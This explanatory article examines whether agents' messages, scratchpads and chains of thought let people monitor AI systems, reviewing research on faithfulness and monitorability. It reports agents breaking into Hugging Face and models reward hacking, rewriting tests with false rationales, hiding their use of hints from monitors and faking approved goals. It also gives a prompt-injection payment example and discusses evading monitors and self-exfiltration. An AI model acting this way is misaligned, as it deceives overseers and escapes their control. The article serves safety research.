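# Natural-language agent communication as a tool for AI safety: messages, scratchpads and translated internal states

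## What an AI agent leaves behind that people can read

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a browser or a command line. Because language models take in and produce text, a working agent leaves behind notes on what to do next, commands, the output of those commands and, where several agents share a job, the messages between them. Developers and safety researchers read this material to find out what agents are doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends such reading as one of several layers of defence because it can expose harmful intent before an agent acts. There can be a lot to read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An outside team investigating the break-in had more than 70,000 messages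 and files and about 1,300 transcripts of reasoning and actions to work from, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, the research organisation that led the investigation.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software splits a text into tokens and replaces each with an integer that marks its place in the model's vocabulary. The model then produces more integers, which software turns back into text. Bolin (2026) describes this process in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

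The model produces its output one token at a time. Each token normally takes one forward pass, which is one run through all the network's layers in order. At each token position, a layer combines numbers from the previous layer with numbers from earlier positions in the text and produces a new list of numbers, called an activation. From the last layer's activation, the network calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "free delivery starts at fifty", for instance, "euros" might get 70% and "pounds" 10%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Software draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the end of the text, and the next forward pass begins.

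A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so the network cannot take longer over a hard token than over an easy one. Each layer can use activations from earlier positions, but only from the layers below it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a result from the top of the network can return to the bottom layers only through a token. The network must therefore write a result down before it can run that result through all its layers again.

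To turn such a model into an agent, a developer wraps it in a loop. A surrounding program, called a harness, sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to print a file. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again with the full prompt. The loop ends when the model gives an answer without a tool request. Bolin notes that a single job can run to hundreds of tool calls, and in Codex each call to the model is stateless, so the model has only the prompt to work from.

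### Four records of one small repair

Suppose a shop's program is meant to waive the delivery charge on orders of €50 or more. One of its automatic tests fails because the program still adds the charge to an order of exactly €50. The owner asks an agent to fix the program and gives it a second agent to help.

In the first model call, the agent writes a few lines of reasoning, which conclude that the fault is probably in the comparison with 50, and asks to print the file with the delivery rules. The harness runs the command and appends the file. One line waives the charge when the total is greater than 50, but the rule needs "greater than or equal to". In its next lines of reasoning, the agent decides to change that line but adds that other parts of the program may contain the same mistake. It writes to its helper: "Please check whether any other file compares an order total with 50." The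 helper searches the code and replies that the refund file does. The first agent edits both files, runs the tests, gets fourteen passes and tells the owner that free delivery now starts at exactly €50.

The first record left from this afternoon's work is a chain of thought, the text that the model wrote before each action. Only the model has to read it, as working memory in later forward passes. The text can omit anything that the network worked out inside those passes. The wrong comparison may have registered in the activations as soon as the file appeared in the prompt, in which case the written reasoning starts from the conclusion. Korbak and colleagues call such traces incomplete representations of the reasoning behind an output. People outside the company that runs the model may see even less. In the sample log that Bolin prints, each stretch of reasoning appears as a short readable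 summary next to an encrypted block, which OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

An agent writes a message for another agent to read. The first agent wrote its request for a helper whose context window, the text a model can take in at one call, contained none of the first agent's reasoning. A sender can leave out what the recipient does not need, and more than that; the request above mentions neither the failing test nor the planned change. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an experimental feature for teams of agents. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the software writes each message into a mailbox file that belongs to the recipient. The user can open any team member's transcript and write to that agent directly. When the session ends, the software deletes the team's directory, including the mailboxes, but keeps the shared task list. It also keeps session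 transcripts for a period that the user can set, so whether anyone can reconstruct a conversation between agents a month later depends partly on that setting.

The harness writes the action log. It records the model's requests and the tools' results in order, both for the model's next call and for any engineer who wants to retrace the run. In the shop's case, the log shows two edited files and fourteen passed tests. It doesn't show why the agent looked at the refund file (the messages do), and it holds only what the tools reported. If the test command had also overwritten a settings file without printing anything about it, the log would not show the change. In long runs, when the text nears the limit of the context window, Codex replaces the history in the prompt with a shorter substitute, a step that Bolin calls compaction. An early version used a written summary. The current one includes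 an encrypted item that people can't read, so anyone who wants the complete log has to store it separately.

Activations are lists of numbers that a network computes on the way to each token, for use by later layers and positions. They omit less than messages or scratchpads because everything the network does passes through them, including steps that never reach the text. But each activation covers only one layer at one position, and the software that runs the model normally discards it after use. There are also a great many of them. A network with 100 layers and activations of 10,000 numbers each would compute a million numbers per token, or 300 million for half a page of reasoning (300 tokens).

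People can read the first three records directly because they are written in human and programming languages, which the model learned from text that people wrote. Korbak and colleagues argue that this early training makes models tend to use written reasoning much as people use language, although the architecture does not require this, and a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings. Activations follow no such shared convention. Nobody assigned a meaning to the 4,012th number in a list of activations, and a person learns nothing from reading the list. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) compares activations to neural activity in the brain, which is also hard to decode, and describes a method for turning them into text.

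### From scratchpads to reasoning models

In the conference talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) recalls that ten years earlier, researchers expected agents to develop from networks that reason in high-dimensional vector spaces rather than in readable text. Overseers could have judged such agents only by their behaviour. Researchers originally introduced readable reasoning to improve models' poor arithmetic.

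Because a model's forward pass has a fixed depth, a model that has to answer at once has no room for a long calculation. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) therefore trained models to write the intermediate steps in text they called a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 and 7 give 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 give 8, and then the answer, 86. The training sums had up to eight digits, and the hardest test sums had nine or ten. On these longer sums, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while models with one improved steadily with size. On polynomials, a large model with four worked examples in its prompt went from 8.8% correct to 20.1% when it used a scratchpad. But when a model had only 374 programming problems to learn from, it predicted the output of Python programs correctly 5% of the time with a scratchpad and 10%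 without. The scratchpads also recorded in text intermediate results that had previously existed only as activations, and Nye and colleagues could read them to see where a model had gone wrong.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got similar behaviour without any extra training. They put eight worked problems into the prompt, with the steps in ordinary sentences, and the model then wrote out its own steps in the same way. With PaLM, a Google model of 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), this set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The method helped only models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored worse than when they answered directly.

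Two of Wei and colleagues' control experiments tested whether the written reasoning itself improved accuracy. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, which gave it extra tokens but no content. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Accuracy stayed near the baseline both times, so for these models the gain depended on meaningful text that came before the answer. Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains of thought that had led another Google model, LaMDA, to a right answer, and found all but two of them logically and mathematically correct. They wrote that a chain of thought suggests how the model might have arrived at an answer, but that a full account of the computation remained an open question.

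Writers still use "scratchpad" and "chain of thought" loosely. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) reserves "scratchpad" for a workspace in which later steps reuse stored results, and treats a chain of thought as a simpler sequence of steps. In a wider sense, a scratchpad is any text a model writes for its own use, including notes it keeps between steps. A chain of thought is then the scratchpad a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts.

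Reasoning models arrived in late 2024, when developers began to train models to produce long chains of thought instead of asking for them in the prompt. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first such model. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary instead.

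The Chinese developer DeepSeek then published a recipe in detail. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a first version, R1-Zero, whose reward had two parts: one for a correct final answer, which a fixed rule or a set of program tests could check, and one for placing the reasoning between the prescribed markers. The content of the reasoning earned nothing. For each question the model made 16 attempts, and the procedure compared every attempt with its group:

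advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0, the mean is 0.25, not counting the format part. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the token sequences in the right attempts more likely, including whatever reasoning came before the answer, and makes those in the wrong attempts less likely. During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew longer, with more checking and more alternative approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. Korbak and colleagues observe that prompted chains of thought from older models had a different origin, because they were subject to the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output.

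Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule instead of doing the intended task. An agent would be reward hacking if it rewrote the failing test instead of repairing the shop's program. DeepSeek-AI gave this risk as a reason for scoring R1-Zero's answers with fixed rules, because models trained to act as scorers had proved vulnerable to it in large-scale training.

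Rewarding R1-Zero for right answers did not keep its chains of thought readable. They were often hard to follow, and some switched between English and Chinese partway through. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek-AI first trained on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, then added a reward for the share of words in the target language. The text became easier to read, but performance dropped slightly.

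## The argument that readable communication supports oversight

In August 2022, two years before the first reasoning models, the engineer and safety researcher Tamera Lanham published a research proposal, *Externalized reasoning oversight*. Lanham argued that developers should make language models think out loud and use the text to oversee them. Researchers would need tests of whether the written reasoning had led to the answer, models that passed those tests, and tools that scanned the reasoning for deception or power-seeking before anyone acted on the answer. Lanham considered training models to reason acceptably, but warned that this might push them to disguise their reasoning. Lanham also suggested building models with fewer layers, which might depend more on what they wrote down.

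Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) made a related case about agents in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. These agents are programs that repeatedly call a language model and store their goals in ordinary language. A person can read those goals, and the agent's behaviour follows from its stored goals and beliefs much as a person's would. The two philosophers argue that this design eases the problems of uninterpretability, rewards that fail to capture what designers want, and goals that generalise wrongly beyond training. Their argument does not require agents to have real beliefs or desires, but it does require knowing how the software uses the stored text, because an agent whose program reversed each instruction before acting would do the opposite of its to-do list.

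For agents that reason, keep notes and message each other, the argument needs four premises:

1. Hard plans and joint work have to pass through text.
2. People who read the text understand it as the agents do.
3. Nothing has shaped the text to mislead its readers.
4. Someone reads the text in time and can act on it.

All four conditions must hold for the same behaviour. A plan may pass through text, for example, but oversight still fails if nobody understands the text or if someone understands it too late to act.

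### Why long plans pass through text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers in each forward pass. If each layer counts as one step, a 60-layer model can perform about 60 dependent steps before it has to write a token. Each token it writes lets the next forward pass build on earlier ones, so a model that writes 300 tokens can perform up to 18,000 steps in sequence.

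The limit applies to the length of the chain, not the amount of work. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions but only ten rounds, because a network can add all the pairs at once, then all the pairs of sums, and so on. A plan in which each move depends on the outcome of the last has no obvious shortcut of this kind. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure of chain length called opaque serial depth. It is the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, that a system can run between one readable point and the next.

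The measure builds on theorems about circuits, which are networks of simple operations. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2022), among others, show that shallow circuits can compute whatever a transformer of fixed depth computes in one pass. The depth of these circuits is constant or grows with the logarithm of the input's length, depending on the assumptions. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve efficiently step by step cannot be solved by circuits this shallow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions when outcomes are uncertain. Korbak and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2024) for the result that a chain of thought makes a transformer strictly more powerful.

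These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. They don't say which tasks a particular 60-layer model can finish in one pass, and a single layer contains many elementary operations. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the safety organisation Redwood Research, give an approximation for a standard transformer:

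depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers an activation contains, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, activations of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 operations to the chain, and the whole pass contributes 5,160. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who define an elementary operation slightly differently, calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models that range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. These are bounds on what the architecture permits. A chain of several thousand operations may leave room for a good deal of unwritten reasoning, but the count does not show which tasks a model could complete within it.

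The count is more useful for comparing designs. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and they expect depth to grow slowly if developers only make standard transformers bigger. A design that feeds activations back through the layers could increase it greatly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the depth of the company's current frontier models, including its flagship GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But Sheffield and colleagues report that Astra's chain of thought has substantially lower monitorability than those of earlier OpenAI models, so monitors can predict less about its behaviour from the text. They say the cause is unclear but think greater depth may have contributed.

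The same reasoning applies to teams of agents. Agents have separate context windows, so one can use another's findings only if something passes between them. Sheffield and colleagues point out that as long as the agents exchange only text, the team has no more opaque depth than one forward pass. If they exchanged activations instead, the chain would continue from agent to agent, and a hundred passes in a row through the 60-layer model above would make a chain of 516,000 operations. Copies of one model can sometimes coordinate without exchanging anything, which leaves no message for anyone to read. Eric Drexler, a researcher who writes about systems built from many AI models, observes in a forum comment that copies give identical responses to identical inputs. Two copies with the same instructions may therefore make matching choices.

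Korbak and colleagues distinguish the need to think out loud from a mere tendency to do so. A model needs the text if it fails the task without it. On easier tasks, a model may write out of habits it acquired in training, even if it could succeed without writing. As evidence of this tendency, Korbak reports that models often cannot keep a piece of information out of their chain of thought even when a user tells them to. The tendency could fade if, for example, developers penalise long reasoning or a model learns that monitors read its text. Korbak and colleagues could not say how much of monitoring's success so far comes from need and how much from tendency.

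A long task forces a model to write down some of the information it uses, but not necessarily the part that would alarm a reader. An agent could write out thousands of harmless engineering steps and decide the purpose of the finished product within a single forward pass. Developers can also train a model to do several previously written steps in one pass. Sheffield and colleagues note that this does not change the model's depth, though it leaves readers with less text.

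Some harmful acts need no planning. An agent with the right password can delete a customer database with one command. The Frontier Model Forum's brief acknowledges that monitoring a chain of thought will miss harms that take no complex reasoning. But Korbak and colleagues argue that many of the gravest risks, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control or sabotaging its work, probably require planning ahead and avoiding detection. They leave open whether this is true of the most serious harms in general, and they expect people to trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks. Withholding the password is a better defence against the one-command deletion than reading the agent's text.

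### Whether readers and agents understand the same thing

Any figure for opaque depth depends on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that produces many tokens in parallel and revises them over repeated steps. The model's opaque depth is 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if people can read what it carries from one step to the next, and 28.6 times if they can't.

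Sheffield and colleagues count text as a readable point if the model first learned to produce it from human-understandable material, and if developers have neither added new kinds of output nor altered the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data. A chain of thought that turns to gibberish during later training still counts. Because these criteria concern the model's origins, researchers can calculate the depth before training starts, but the depth does not show whether anyone can follow the resulting text.

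The best reason to expect people to understand a model's chain of thought is its early training on human writing, which rewards it for using words as people do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that reinforcement learning has so far shaped chains of thought less than this early training has, but that the balance may shift as developers scale up reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese was a mild case of drift away from ordinary human writing. Readers can check their understanding by using the text alone to answer questions about a run, such as which steps led to the answer, when experimenters already know the correct responses.

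Messages can become hard to follow even when every word is ordinary English. Suppose one agent writes to another, "Same problem as Tuesday, please treat the other file the same way." The second agent has Tuesday's messages in its context window, but a person who opens today's transcript does not see them. A commenter on Drexler's forum post *Role Architectures* (2023) predicted that AI systems talking to each other in human language would begin to encode content that human readers miss, and that more training would make this worse. The commenter offered no experiment to support this. Shorthand like "same problem as Tuesday" is a much milder problem than a hidden code, but in both cases the meaning depends on something outside the text.

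Another participant in that discussion compared the problem to lawyers' jargon and suggested that it depends on how often a group also has to make itself understood to outsiders. Drexler has similarly suggested elsewhere that developers could vary how much background the sender and recipient share to make their messages easier to interpret. For example, the shop's owner could bring in a new helper for every job. The first agent would then have to write which file it meant and which rule was wrong, which would make its messages longer. This would discourage shorthand but do little about a code that every copy of the model had learned in training.

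### What could make the text misleading

A model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent when training rewards only the final answer. R1-Zero was trained this way, except that it was also rewarded for following a format. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought may contain what training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave. Models caught exploiting flaws in their reward or tampering with a task have often said so in their reasoning, using phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

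Messages between agents have less of this protection because an agent writes them for a recipient. If developers reward agents for output that looks helpful or harmless, that reward can shape these messages as it shapes answers to users.

Training meant to make reasoning more honest can end up changing only its appearance. In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) penalised models for reasoning that did not match how they reached their answers. The models complied on the surface, but their answers often did not depend on the chain of thought's content, so a reader would have found detailed strategies that had no effect on the outcome.

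The Frontier Model Forum's brief recommends that, other things being equal, developers not train chains of thought to look nice. It declines to recommend publishing them, because public exposure would give developers a motive to tidy them up. The brief allows for exceptions to the training norm, because supervising a model's reasoning directly might improve safety enough to outweigh the loss of monitorability.

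Task difficulty is a second protection. If a model needs its chain of thought as working memory to succeed, filling it with a cover story makes the task harder. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two studies of such tasks in which models struggled to both evade a monitor and perform well, although they expect that sufficiently capable models could eventually learn to do both.

### Reading in time, and what an action log would miss

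A chain of thought comes before the action it leads to, so a monitor can intervene before the agent acts. A monitor is a person or model that reads an agent's text or actions to detect a stated kind of behaviour. According to Korbak and colleagues, the system can respond to an alarm by blocking the action, replacing it with a safer one or sending the case for closer review. A monitor that often raises false alarms can still be useful, because the system can reject many harmless attempts if it is easy to ask the agent for another.

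People alone could not read agents' messages at scale. One person would need about 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, to read the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face break-in once, at half a minute each. The investigators did their reading after the attack, when the text could help explain the break-in but no longer prevent it. Developers can use models as monitors to speed up the reading, but a monitor that can only file a report cannot stop the action it reports.

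A monitor that reads a message in time can also miss the problem. Suppose that changing the shop's refund file makes the program recalculate three years of old orders and send out thousands of small payments. The agent writes that it will correct the same mistake in this file. It never considered the old orders, so it has no bad intention to reveal. Lanham's proposal was aimed at reasoning that overseers would disapprove of, and this agent's reasoning contains none. To object, a monitor would have to work out the consequences for itself. Asking every agent to list the likely side effects of a change would catch some of these cases, but only those that the agent or the monitor can foresee.

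Where the premises hold, the text has uses that an action log can't replace, the most direct of which is stopping an action. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone might plant an instruction to send money on a web page that an agent reads. If the agent obeyed, the log would contain the page and, several calls later, a payment, with nothing to connect the two. Korbak and colleagues quote a model's reasoning in a case of this kind: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor that reads this sentence before the harness makes the payment can block it without having to guess why the agent is paying.

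The text can help establish a motive after the event. If the shop's agent had rewritten the failing test instead of the delivery rule, the log would show one edited file and fourteen passed tests. The agent might have concluded that the test was wrong, or it might have been reward hacking, and the reasoning it wrote just before the edit would be the best evidence of which it was. Korbak and colleagues also report that models' chains of thought often reveal when they are only pretending to have goals that people approve of, so a developer can learn of a problem while the model is still behaving well.

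Developers also read chains of thought to find faults in their own training and tests. A correct answer looks the same whether the model solved the problem or remembered the solution, but the reasoning may show which happened. It may also show that the model recognised the test as a test, which can change how it behaves, or that a bug in the test harness, rather than the model, caused a recorded failure.

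### The risk of false assurance

Critics worry that a page of sensible reasoning reassures people too much. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes three ways in which such text can fail as evidence. The model may have settled on its answer first and written a plausible explanation afterwards. It may conceal information within sentences that seem readable. Or it may do its actual reasoning in its activations and write meaningless filler.

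How much a clean text is worth depends on how often misbehaviour leaves a trace in it. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 runs involve misbehaviour, and that a monitor flags 60 of those and 198 of the harmless ones. A flagged run then has a 23% chance of being a bad one, compared with 1% before anyone read it. For a run that the monitor passes, the chance falls to 0.4%. Now suppose that the model can usually misbehave without writing about it, so the monitor flags only 5 of the 100 bad runs. The chance for a run that passes is then 0.97%, practically what it was before. (The numbers are invented, and in practice nobody knows the true rate of misbehaviour.)

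Korbak and colleagues accept this point. They write that where a model doesn't need to think out loud, monitoring can detect some misbehaviour but does not by itself provide strong evidence of safety. A clean chain of thought therefore doesn't prove that an agent is safe, but the text is still worth checking for warning signs, since an admission of misbehaviour is informative even if many runs with misbehaviour contain none. The danger is that people will rely too heavily on a clean result, for instance if a developer relaxes an agent's permissions because months of transcripts have looked fine. A clean text deserves more weight on tasks that the model has failed without a chain of thought, but only for the parts of a plan that are too long to fit in a forward pass.

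### Testing the proposal instead of reading the messages

Drexler replied to the commenter who predicted hidden content that overseers may not need to understand the messages. *Role Architectures* proposes dividing a large task among AI systems that draft plans, criticise them and carry them out, while people choose between the plans with the help of AI evaluations. Drexler agreed that using human language does not ensure that people can interpret what AI systems write, and he saw strong advantages in letting the systems communicate in vectors, lists of numbers that can express more than words. He thought it mattered more that people could interpret the final proposal than the process that produced it. A plan has to name concrete actions, which makes it readable to a basic degree, and evaluators can favour plans whose explanations stand up under scrutiny. He added that even people need software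 tools as well as natural language for design and analysis.

Some products can clearly be checked without reading the communication that produced them. A program that checks a formal mathematical proof accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, regardless of whether the mathematicians or models that found the proof exchanged English sentences or vectors. Much engineering is somewhat similar, since a test rig can load a bridge component until it breaks without anyone reading the designers' letters.

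The argument for relying on tests alone weakens when the tests cover only part of what matters. All fourteen of the shop's tests could pass while the new refund rule paid out on three years of old orders, because none of them involved an old order. Someone reading the agents' messages might have seen the remark that the refund file also handles past purchases, and known to test one. Without readable messages, evaluators have to think of every such case themselves.

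Drexler's scheme also relies on evaluators that do not side with the systems they evaluate. If both are AI systems and they can exchange vectors, people will find it hard to check whether the evaluators are independent. In another comment, Drexler proposes using different models, arguing that deliberate diversity can almost guarantee that AI systems fail to align with each other against people. His argument is a conjecture about systems that nobody had built, and it would not apply to teams made of copies of a single model.

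Agents also run commands, open connections and change files before they propose anything. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without first submitting a plan for approval. The design in *Role Architectures* reduces this risk by giving each system a narrow task, a limited set of actions and low stakes for any single mistake. An agent that works for days with a command line and network access has none of those limits unless a developer imposes them.

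The post asks for more transparency than Drexler's comment does. Its research agenda recommends studying what systems read, write and communicate. It mentions natural language as one way to make memory interpretable, and a more ambitious alternative in which agents would communicate in vectors designed to be explainable. The Frontier Model Forum's brief is more cautious about reasoning inside a single model. It says that, other things being equal, developers should prefer designs that need a written chain of thought until tools for interpreting activations offer similar insight. In January 2026, it judged that these tools did not.

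## Faithful reasoning and monitorable reasoning

Researchers use separate terms for whether a text is readable, truthful or useful, because it can be one without the others. Arguments for keeping a written chain of thought can blur these distinctions.

Legibility is the degree to which a reader can understand a text as written. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) grade it from 0 to 4 in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Gibberish scores 0, and text the user can follow throughout scores 4. Text in a different language from the prompt also scores 0, because they assume the person who wrote the prompt will be the first to check the output. Muddled or mistaken reasoning loses no marks as long as a reader can follow it.

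Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought describes the process that produced the answer or action. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the wording of Jacovi and Goldberg, who say a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction".

Monitorability is the degree to which a given monitor can predict a given property of behaviour from what it reads, so a claim about monitorability needs to name both the monitor and the property. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) distinguish three types of property: what influenced an answer, which steps led to it, and whether the output has some feature, such as cheating on a coding task. A monitor can predict one of these well but another poorly from the same text.

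Suppose the shop's agent rewrites the failing test instead of the delivery rule, because its training rewarded passed tests. It writes, "The shop changed its delivery rule in March, so this test is out of date. I'll correct it." The shop changed nothing in March. The text is legible but unfaithful, and a monitor looking for reward hacking would probably let the edit through.

Now suppose the agent writes, "Hard to find where this goes wrong. Easier to change the expected value so the test passes." This leaves out nearly all of the process, including how the agent found the test and which repairs the network considered in its activations. But the monitor needs only the second sentence, which is why Korbak and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can be a valuable safety layer without representing the whole reasoning process.

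Finally, suppose that the agent writes a full and accurate account of the same plan in a code that neither the owner nor the monitor can read. The account is faithful but useless to them. Giving the monitor a decoder would raise monitorability without changing the text. Emmons and Zimmermann's scheme allows for this case with a separate score for coverage, which measures whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A completely illegible text can get full marks for coverage if an expert who decodes it finds every step.

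Emmons and colleagues found that illegible reasoning was rare in the five models they examined, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. On difficult problems that the models solved, average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum and coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all five models, including itself, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, another of the five, gave similar scores. Some of DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought omitted most of the required calculation. High scores do not rule out a readable but false rationale, because the grader is given only the text and cannot compare it with what the network computed.

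### Changing the prompt and changing the reasoning

Researchers can't measure faithfulness directly because they can't yet read a network's computation as a line of reasoning. Instead, they change the prompt or the chain of thought and see how this affects the answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added a bias to the prompt, for example by having the correct options in the worked examples follow a positional pattern, or by attributing an answer to an authority. On tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, the models' answers moved towards the bias while their chains of thought gave other reasons, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). The forum post *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* notes that this result contradicts the simple picture that the question leads to the chain of thought and the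 chain of thought alone leads to the answer. The experiment could not show whether the bias reached the answer by another route or altered the reasoning without appearing in it.

In 2022, Lanham called for tests of whether a model's written reasoning leads to its answer. A year later, Lanham and colleagues ran several such tests by changing the chain of thought. They used a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, the model wrote 100 chains of thought, which averaged four sentences.

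In the truncation test, the model answered each question with none of its chain of thought, then with only the first sentence, then with the first two, and so on. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after four, the last three probably made no difference. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% on three sets of school science questions.

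The inserted-error test adds a mistake to a model's reasoning and checks whether the model carries it through to its answer. One AQuA problem states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of these owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6%. This was not one of the answer options, so it chose 4.67%.

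For both tests, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original reasoning they had kept. The area above the curve is a score for how much the answer depended on the text, and it is 0 if changing the text never changed the answer.

| Question set | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Dependence (truncation) | Dependence (inserted errors) |
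|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA, logic questions | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag, text completion | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy, school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On ARC Easy, the model could already answer almost every question without written reasoning, so the reasoning could add little. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy. A model's answers can therefore depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning doesn't make them more accurate.

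A third test checked for hidden codes. Another model, which had not seen the question, reworded the beginning of each chain of thought, and the first model then finished the reasoning and answered. Accuracy should have fallen if the exact wording had carried hidden information, but it stayed about the same on almost all the tasks. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots of various lengths didn't improve accuracy, as Wei and colleagues had also found.

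Larger models tended to depend less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, dependence fell as models grew and as the sums became easier. A developer who replaces an agent with a more capable one may therefore get answers that depend less on the agent's reasoning for the same task.

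None of these tests shows that a chain of thought is faithful. A model might settle on an answer at once and then truthfully write down why, so cutting the text would not change the answer. Another model might depend on every sentence it writes and still leave out a decisive influence. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that without independent knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, they could only rule out particular ways the text might be unfaithful.

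### What reasoning models disclosed about hints

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the biased-prompt test to reasoning models. They inserted six types of hint into questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science problems. The hints were a user's opinion, an appeal to consistency with an earlier answer, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata, a leak from the grading code, and an answer from an unethical source.

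The evaluation covered cases where the hint changed the model's answer, and scored a chain of thought as faithful if it acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed its use of hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than faithful ones, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions. Rewarding the models for correct answers improved disclosure a little before the improvement levelled off.

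The reward-hacking result was much worse. When reinforcement learning taught a model to use hints more often, the model mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases. *AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful*, a commentary on the study, doubts that this is a central case of reward hacking and suggests "rationalizing", "cheating" or "falsification" as closer descriptions. A model can exploit a hint just by giving the option it points to, whereas the shop's agent would have to find the test file, work out what to change and run the tests again. This difference may explain why the model rarely mentioned the hints, while in many other cases models wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw.

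Later results show that disclosure varies widely between models. Young gave the same six types of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted disclosure better than its size did. The models disclosed appeals to consistency least often (35.5%), followed by users' opinions (53.9%). In a separate keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers, but it could also arise because answers leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a monitor that saw only the answers would miss most of the acknowledgements.

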